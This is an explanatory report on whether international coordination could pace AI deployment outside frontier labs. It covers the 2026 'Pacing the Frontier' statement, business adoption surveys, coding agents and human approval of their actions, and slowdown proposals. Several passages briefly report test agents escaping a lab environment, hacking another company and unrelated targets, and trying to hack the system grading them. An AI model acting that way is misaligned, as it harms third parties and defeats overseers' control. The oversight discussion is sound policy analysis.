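# Whether International Coordination Can Govern the Pace of AI Deployment Beyond Frontier Labs

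## What would it mean to pace AI deployment?

Pacing a technology means deliberately setting how fast it proceeds, rather than stopping it. The word entered AI politics in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then become too capable for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted the option because they believed competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

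Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* came from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. A copy saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) put the total at close to 1,400 by mid-September. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The timing also helped, because a week before the statement OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees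 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The signatories had different views on pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "pace" would mean. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, according to a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, in the newsletter thezvi.

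Nearly all of this argument concerns how fast the labs build new models, and few of the signatories' comments address how fast everyone else puts them to use. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic was unusual in calling for binding oversight of deployment as well as development. Mowshowitz, who backed the statement, advised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that any intervention should avoid interfering with the spread of AI through the economy, including in self-driving vehicles and drug discovery.

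In September 2026, days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development, Anna Tavis pointed out that far more companies buy and use AI tools than build them. Tavis chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies. In an interview with Dunham (2026) for *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, she asked what pacing means for the companies that use AI: "How are we pacing deployment, and what needs to happen?"

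### The basic terms

Development is the training and improvement of AI models. Deployment is the use of a model in real operations, whether by its maker or a customer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the broader social process through which adoption rises. They stress that availability is different from use, because a company can release a free product worldwide in an afternoon, but people still need time to change how they work. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters for anyone who wants to slow adoption.

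A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or changes software. The simplest ones suggest the next line. Others work as AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools, with limited human direction. The amount of direction varies widely, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed five levels based on the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At the next, the user is a collaborator who plans and works alongside the agent, and then a consultant who provides expertise and preferences when the agent requests them. An approver steps in only when the agent fails or reaches a risky action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework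 (ARC)* (2026), a later scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the same levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases.

Companies get models in two ways. The simpler is to pay a provider and send requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines or a cloud host's. The provider can then limit, alter or cut off the service. Companies can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on hardware they own or rent, and nobody can recall the downloaded copy. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 open letter on open-weight models, but it wrote in its own response that it had never advocated banning such models, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

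Governments can coordinate through instruments that bind them more or less tightly. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A political declaration records a shared intention without creating legal obligations. A shared standard specifies a technical requirement or procedure, such as how to test a model before release. It has an effect once companies follow it or a law or contract requires it. According to Gold, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and several rival chief executives endorsed the idea. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that if only some countries adopt safety norms, development can migrate to places with weaker oversight. All three instruments have this weakness, and deployment can migrate in the same way.

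### Who sets the pace at a payments company?

A hypothetical payments company in Ireland gives coding agents access to the live systems that move its customers' money. The agent in this example is a real product, Anthropic's Claude Code, whose settings changed in the summer of 2026 in a way that makes the chain of decisions unusually easy to follow.

The lab acts first, deciding whether to train a model, when to release it, to whom and at what price. It keeps some control after release as long as customers reach the model through a provider. If it publishes the weights, it loses that control immediately.

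Between the lab and the payments company there may be a cloud host, which chooses which models to offer and in which regions, and a software vendor, which builds the model into a product and picks the default settings. With Claude Code, the lab and the vendor are the same firm. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would stop asking the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated classifier would check the actions, block those that looked destructive or irreversible, and allow the rest. Customers on the enterprise plan, and those using Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, still had to turn this mode on themselves, because Anthropic wanted their administrators to have time to review the change. It planned to make the mode their default in the following month.

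A large number of users moved up about one rung on the autonomy ladder because a vendor changed a default. An agreement that covered only the training of new models would not have applied to that change. If the Irish company buys its access through a cloud host, it gets a few weeks' grace only because of the contract it signed.

The payments company has the most direct control over this use. Its administrators can set the default for the whole organisation or turn the automatic mode off. They also decide whether an agent works with a test copy of the payment system or the real one. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include changes to a live payment system. Garner Health, by contrast, made automatic mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Companies also don't always follow their own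 rules. In an Ernst & Young survey reported in IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down*, 47% of US AI leaders said their organisation had bypassed its own AI governance process for urgent deployments.

A firm may believe that a person approves every step an AI agent takes when its engineers have, in practice, already let the agent run on its own. Before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. About 62% had at some point switched the checks off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer directly), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its new default, so it had a motive to make manual review look bad, but they come from its records of actual use.

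The last party is a competitor. Suppose a rival in Singapore gives its own agents the same access and starts to ship features twice as fast. The rival controls none of the Irish company's settings, but it makes waiting riskier. *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in Mint, describes the same pressure among banks: Anthropic has started a joint venture that places its engineers inside non-technology companies, some banks may soon have far better chatbots as a result, and the others will feel they have to follow. Tavis called the employers' position a prisoner's dilemma. If the Singapore firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, only its managers and its government can slow it down, because no lab or vendor can.

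### Four things "slower" could mean

Emilie Schario, a vice-president of engineering at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew that she could not say what a slowdown would look like in practice because people do not agree on what the word means. Anton Leicht points out in his exchange with Singer that the frontier labs have not settled whether "paced" development refers to model capabilities, computing power allocation, or how a lab divides its resources between building new systems and deploying current ones. A lab that complied by shifting resources from building to deploying would slow its research and might well speed up everyone else's adoption.

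Slower deployment could mean that fewer people and firms use AI, or at least the strongest models. Governments could require licences, or providers could restrict sales by customer or by country. The payments company would either have access or not, which makes this kind of slowing the easiest to count. However, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the July statement that "we may slow access without slowing the frontier", because rules that apply only to public models might push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that a select few can use.

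Deployment could also be paced by giving agents less autonomy while keeping the number of users the same. The payments company would keep its agents, but a person would have to approve every change to the live system. The evidence for this approach is poor. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own code, and an engineer with real customers' money at stake might read more carefully. Still, Feng and colleagues had already listed meaningless approvals as an open problem for agents of this kind. In Anthropic's data, users who routinely approved single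 commands rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so requiring people to approve plans might achieve more than requiring them to approve each step.

Users can also give AI more autonomy without any change in the models. In a separate study, Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product also improved over those months, so trust was not the only cause. New users let about 20% of sessions run without any manual approval, and experienced users grant more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

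A third possibility is to keep AI out of certain sensitive uses, or to allow it there only after tests. The payments company could let agents work on its marketing website but not on the ledger. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic analysis of rapid AI adoption, describes mandatory evaluations in high-impact fields as a way to slow diffusion in those sectors while leaving lower-risk ones free. To some extent this already happens. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools for criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of the lag to safety. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed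 antibiotics for sepsis. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

Finally, "slower" could refer to a longer delay between a model's release and its wide use. Everyone would eventually get the new model for every purpose, but the payments company would run last year's version on its live systems until others had found the faults in the new one. Such delays arise without any rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants took between one and four years to go from release to widespread use among software developers. Experts disagree about whether such gaps will now close quickly. Maya Mikhailov of the company Savvi AI told PYMNTS in *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the most advanced models anyway. An agreement on delay would try to lengthen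 the gap, or at least stop it from shrinking.

Countries could agree on any one of these aims without the others. They could ban agents from changing live payment systems without a person's consent while the number of firms with coding assistants doubled. They could impose a six-month wait for new models in banking and put no limit on autonomy afterwards. The aims can also conflict, since a licence that only large firms can afford would reduce the number of users but let the rest automate as much as they liked. Each aim also needs its own measure. Surveys can count the firms that use AI, but a government would need usage records held by vendors, like the ones Anthropic drew on, to find out how often a person still checks what an agent does.

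## How fast are companies and employees adopting AI agents?

The main official count of companies that use AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, and ranged by sector from about 40% in information businesses to 14% in retail. A working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed (2026), put the national share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. A firm counts as a user whether it runs agents all day or asked a chatbot one question.

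The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported figures of 50%, 28% and 13% six months earlier, from a survey of 23,717 employees. Use therefore grew steadily, by three to four percentage points on each measure. The share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI rose faster, from 41% to 49%.

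The consultancy McKinsey ran an online survey on AI use within organisations in May and June 2026. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Of those organisations, 44% were scaling it across the enterprise, 34% were piloting it and 22% were still experimenting. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to earnings, about the same as a year before. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents probably care about the subject more than most managers do, so the gap between the survey's figures is more trustworthy than the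 figures themselves.

*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of German employees used some AI tool at work and about 20% used one often or always. The data come from a representative survey of 9,410 employees in the second half of 2024. The German figure is higher than Gallup's, although it is almost two years older, because the interviewers defined AI very broadly, including translation software, voice assistants and robots that work alongside people.

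| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses, period ending 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | AI in one's own job: a few times a year or more / daily | 53% / 16% |
| Arntz and colleagues | German employees, July to December 2024 | Any AI-supported tool at work / often or always | 64% / 20% |
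| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents in 97 nations, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function / scaling, among users | 89% / 44% |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Measured adoption depends partly on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no, a weakness that an analyst pointed out in ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* (2025). The Bureau then began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) review of adoption surveys. The old series had reached about 10% before the change, and the new one averaged about 18% by the end of 2025, according to TechInformed. Most of the apparent jump between the two series came from the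 new wording.

The old question also produced an apparent drop in AI use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in late 2025, reported that the employment-weighted share using AI had fallen to 11% and that a separate survey of workers showed a decline over the summer. Gallup's 2026 figures rule out a lasting stall, at least among employees.

Measured adoption also depends on whether a survey counts firms or people. Most firms are small, so an unweighted count mostly reflects small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put adoption at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Workers report even higher use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the 41% of individuals who said they used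 generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to people using tools that their managers do not know about or do not consider the company's own.

The choice of sample can affect adoption estimates more than any other factor. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census Bureau's figure for firms with four or fewer employees was below 20%. Owners who sign up for a bank's business course are unlikely to be typical, and they may count uses that a Census respondent would forget.

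The difference between chat and agents matters most for the pacing question. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman survey used standalone chatbots, while only 18% used agents and 19% used coding tools. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any single function, at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The same survey can therefore find that nine in ten companies use AI and that only one in ten run agents at scale in software engineering.

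The best evidence on how deeply workers use AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI for. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeded 70% in only one out of six. It did not exceed 70% for any single task. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". People doing nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI at all, which suggests that use could rise a lot without any new capability.

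AI companies also have records of their customers' conversations, which cover many countries. These records cannot give an international adoption rate without outside data, because they contain nothing about people who do not use the product. They are also hard to interpret. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published task data from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The classifiers that sort conversations by task usually have no data on the user's occupation. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations that formally include that task.

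EIG (2026), a US think tank, notes that surveys can miss AI use because workers may not know that the software they use contains AI. If a vendor adds an agent to an accounting package, actual adoption can rise immediately while the survey figure stays the same.

### Coding assistants

Software developers are well ahead of everyone else. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of its surveyed users who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found much higher use when it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. In that survey, 68% used a coding agent at work daily and 90% did so at least weekly, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). The share of developers using Anthropic's Claude Code rose from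 18% in January to 39% by the time of the survey.

Neither company draws a random sample. JetBrains sells a coding agent, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents mostly arrive through its website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, and nearly two thirds of respondents used coding assistants or agents at all, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). That is a smaller share than JetBrains found using agents every day. The level of use is therefore quite uncertain, but it almost certainly rose quickly.

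JetBrains also asked developers how they had produced their code for work in the past month. On average, they said that about 47% came entirely from agents, about 38% was written by hand with AI help, and 27% was written without any. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Experienced developers delegated more than beginners did, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026). About 16% of developers in Europe and the UK let agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with about twice that share in East Asia. These are vendor figures based on developers' memories, but official surveys don't cover this question.

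The measured effect of AI tools on developers' speed has changed over time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reviews three field experiments with 4,867 developers, conducted when assistants mostly suggested lines of code, and reports that access to the tool raised completed tasks by 26%. In early 2025, the nonprofit METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

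Beginning in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR warned that the experiment no longer worked properly because developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it. Others refused to take part at $50 an hour, although the lower pay may have contributed, since the first study paid $150. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the measured speedup is probably too low. Developers' reluctance to work without AI may be better evidence of adoption than the measured speedup.

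The most informative study of a whole company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output was counted in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the main program. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months.

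Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with experience, but the company didn't come close to its target until the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, conditions about as favorable as they get, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

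The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company undid changes stayed flat, as did later fixes, so quality did not visibly suffer. However, according to Harvey's (2025) summary in *DORA 2025*, Google's DORA research programme found that AI increased software teams' throughput but often made delivery less stable. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study of coding agents, concluded that they improved productivity but harmed understanding.

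Human oversight at this company weakened without anyone deciding that it should. The executive set an output target, and the reviewers ran out of time. A rule requiring human review of AI-written code would lead to meaningless approvals, as permission requests do.

### From above and from below

In top-down adoption, managers decide to buy an AI tool. Typically the procurement department negotiates a contract, a security team examines which data and systems the tool can reach, and lawyers check the terms. Administrators then set permissions, and a pilot group tries the tool before everyone else gets access. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to refuse.

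Managers may also push employees hard to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which told every employee that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of 1,155 developers by the software vendor Atlassian, 41% admitted that they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt their employer expected it. Measured adoption therefore includes some unnecessary use meant to satisfy employers.

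Employees bring AI into companies themselves when they use a free chatbot or their own paid subscription for work, a practice often called "shadow AI". Earlier workplace technologies rarely spread this way because someone had to buy machines and train staff first. In the German survey, only about a third of AI users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. Since 64% of employees used AI, roughly four in ten German employees worked mainly with an AI tool they had found themselves. In surveys of German firms, adoption rates ranged from 10% to 27%.

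Some employers who had not introduced AI surely knew that their workers used it and did not mind, and many probably had no position. In the Goldman survey, about 74% of small business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. The Census working paper found the same pattern from the employers' side, with workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of the firms that had adopted AI had no workers using it for their tasks.

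Employees' use of unapproved tools weakens any rule addressed to employers. If governments agreed that companies must register their AI systems, or wait six months before using a new model, the rule would cover only the tools that went through procurement. It would miss an employee who pastes customer records into a personal AI account, and an honest employer might report full compliance because it did not know about that use. Strict rules could make the problem worse if they slow down approved tools while unapproved ones remain easy to open in a browser. Work would then shift from tools with a contract, access controls and logs to tools without them.

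The weakness is smaller for agents than for chatbots, though. Arntz and colleagues found that 45% of people whose employer had introduced their main tool used AI often or always, against 23% of those who had found their own. Specialised tools, such as those that produce diagnoses, also came more often through the employer. An agent that works on a company's payment system needs access to that system, and the employer normally grants it. However, a developer who already has such access may run a personal agent on the same laptop, and that agent can often act with the developer's permissions. The German interviews date from 2024, before coding agents were common, so they can't show how often this happens.

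### What limits the pace now

Poor reliability still limits the most important uses of AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す"定番回帰"とAIとの距離感* (2026). In the Atlassian survey, 65% of developers spent time correcting AI output that didn't do what was intended, and the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Atlassian sells software for managing such work and relied on self-reports, so there is some reason to doubt the size of that fall.

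Old software is another obstacle. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains came mostly in code repositories created since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones. Many banks, insurers and public bodies run on software much older than that and cannot simply start over with new code.

Legal and security concerns slow adoption in some kinds of work. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than one would predict from what it can do, and they suggest that data privacy, compliance and modest technical skills are part of the explanation. In jobs that involve care or safety, liability may have the same effect. Workers with a lot of autonomy adopt AI more than predicted, perhaps because fewer people can stop them. In an early forecast, made in June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects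 by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and inadequate risk controls, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*.

Cost has only recently become a constraint on AI use. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text. The price per token has fallen, but agents use so many more tokens that total bills have risen. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year, so for now the bills are a nuisance but are doing little to slow adoption.

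Reorganising work is the slowest part of adoption. In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents reported large gains from AI. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. This does not prove that redesign causes the gains, because companies that do well may be better at everything. But it fits the Gallup data. Among employees at organisations that had implemented AI, 65% saw a positive effect on their productivity, while only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concluded that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

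### Do organisations set the speed?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor generalise this. They argue that AI methods, products, adoption and diffusion each advance at their own speed, and that faster progress in methods does not automatically speed up the rest. They compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had reorganised their factories and the work in them around electricity. If AI is similar, its economic effects will take decades, and the organisations that adopt it will set the pace far more than the frontier labs do.

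Much of the evidence suggests that adoption is gradual. AI use is broad but shallow, the share of companies with any earnings effect from AI did not change in a year, and even an eager software company with an unlimited budget needed ten months to double one narrow measure of output. Firms have also become fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In late 2025, a little over 20% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and six months later just over 21% were. Firms would not forecast this accurately if AI were spreading faster than their managers could follow.

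Coding is the hard case for the theory because adoption has been fast. Daily use of agents more than doubled in about a year among Stack Overflow's survey respondents, and use of Claude Code doubled in roughly half a year among JetBrains's. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. This suggests that capability sets the pace of adoption, although the company was also rolling out new tools in the same months. He and colleagues could not separate the gains in output by model generation, and the clearest pattern was that people got more out of AI the longer they had used it. So the use of agents may jump when a better model arrives, while the benefits come later, as people learn to use them.

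Programming is also unusually easy to hand over to AI agents. Developers can test code automatically and undo a bad change, they choose many of their own tools, and their work was already text on a computer. Few of these conditions hold in a hospital ward or a warehouse, so the software industry is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere next year. Comparisons with older technologies can also mislead. The bank UBS noted in 2025 that AI was about to cross a 10% threshold that American e-commerce took 24 years to reach, but analysts usually measure e-commerce as a share of retail sales, while the AI figure counts any firm that used AI at least once in a two-week period.

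On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about economic effects and less right about use. That distinction matters for pacing because productivity gains depend on new workflows, training and reorganisation, while accidents can happen without them. An agent with access to a live payment system can delete the wrong records on its first day at a company that has redesigned nothing, and such a company is less likely to have someone watching. Slow diffusion gives societies time to adapt to changes in jobs and industries, but it offers much less protection against such accidents. Diffusion can also speed up without help from the labs. Bick and colleagues found that workers who learn to use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, so workers should keep using it for more tasks even if models stop improving.

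The headline questions in the main surveys also don't cover which systems an agent can change, so a company whose agent drafts emails could give the same answers as one whose agent moves money.

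## Would slowing the frontier labs slow adoption elsewhere?

Most proposals for slowing the frontier labs restrict how a lab builds its next model but would let companies keep using the models already on sale. One of the most detailed would make labs devote most of their computing power to serving customers. Slowing the labs would still affect other companies eventually, because better models would arrive late or not at all, though many companies aren't waiting for the next model.

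### What the proposals do about existing models

The best-known plan is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, and in the summer's incident at OpenAI, a swarm of test agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, agreeing on common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Labs would take longer to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, but none of these steps involves asking customers to use AI less.

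Amodei described four ascending levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. The second highest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles. The highest is a full pause, which he considered unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The bioweapons ban would restrict how AI is used, but it would not affect ordinary businesses. The speed limit and the pause would apply to labs.

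Amodei came closer to addressing deployment in a television interview that same weekend. According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he wanted companies to agree on safety standards for releases, and perhaps on how often they release, with the government taking part. A common release schedule would affect customers directly by determining when they could buy a new model.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Two of his ideas, both quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), matter to companies that use AI. First, the government could block a commercial release that posed an unacceptable risk. Second, a lab that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before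 using it to improve later models. This wait would apply only to the lab's own research, so customers could be using the new model while the lab's researchers were still limited to the old one.

Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published its own options in *How to pace the US frontier* a week after the July statement. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the US government could enforce by requiring labs to spend all their compute, or processing power, on inference (running trained models) for outside customers. Chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. A looser rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the lab has to publish, leaving about 5% for building more capable models.

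Either rule would probably speed up adoption. A hypothetical lab that now gives half of its compute to customers would have to give them 40% more compute under the looser rule and twice as much under the pause. The obvious way to find buyers would be to cut prices or lift usage limits. The labs would keep earning money, so they would presumably have less reason to fight the rule.

The group also suggests letting labs automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before the lab's researchers could use it on their own work, as with Amodei's waiting period. In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to a lab would estimate the chance that its work ends in catastrophe, and the lab would have to keep that chance under a limit, such as 1% a month. This limit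 could lead a lab to withdraw a model from service if it caught the model trying to shape its successor.

An international slowdown would look broadly similar but last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, while an agreement could extend that to years or even decades. But a hurried agreement could hurt adopters badly. As The New Indian Express put it, a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, cutting off customers as well as researchers. With preparation, engineers could modify the chips so that they can run models but not train them. Whether a pause would interrupt the payments company's service could depend on whether that hardware had already been built.

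The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it can be done safely, proposes the strictest limits on development. Its draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Labs have been training their leading models above the 10^24 limit for years. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but it aims to keep current, safe applications available. Companies would continue to adopt existing models but could no longer count on better ones.

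Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal would do more to control deployment. He suggested an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national rules for frontier AI. A country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Running models at scale takes the same chips as training them, so a country that stayed out would also find it harder to serve its companies and hospitals from domestic data centres. Those companies and hospitals could still buy access from abroad, unless the agreement blocked that too.

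Some supporters of preparing for a slowdown insist that adoption should continue. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, "and ideally accelerate it". If automated research became too dangerous, they would encourage labs to shift resources towards safety or towards spreading the benefits of existing models. The think tank they write for, the Institute for Progress, is unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

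### Why adoption would carry on

A pause would leave companies with much capability they haven't used yet. The worker surveys found broad but shallow use, and Anthropic's records suggest that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could feed years of innovation even if frontier work stopped now, provided someone builds the data centres to run them. A rule that moved compute from training to serving customers would supply some of that computing capacity immediately.

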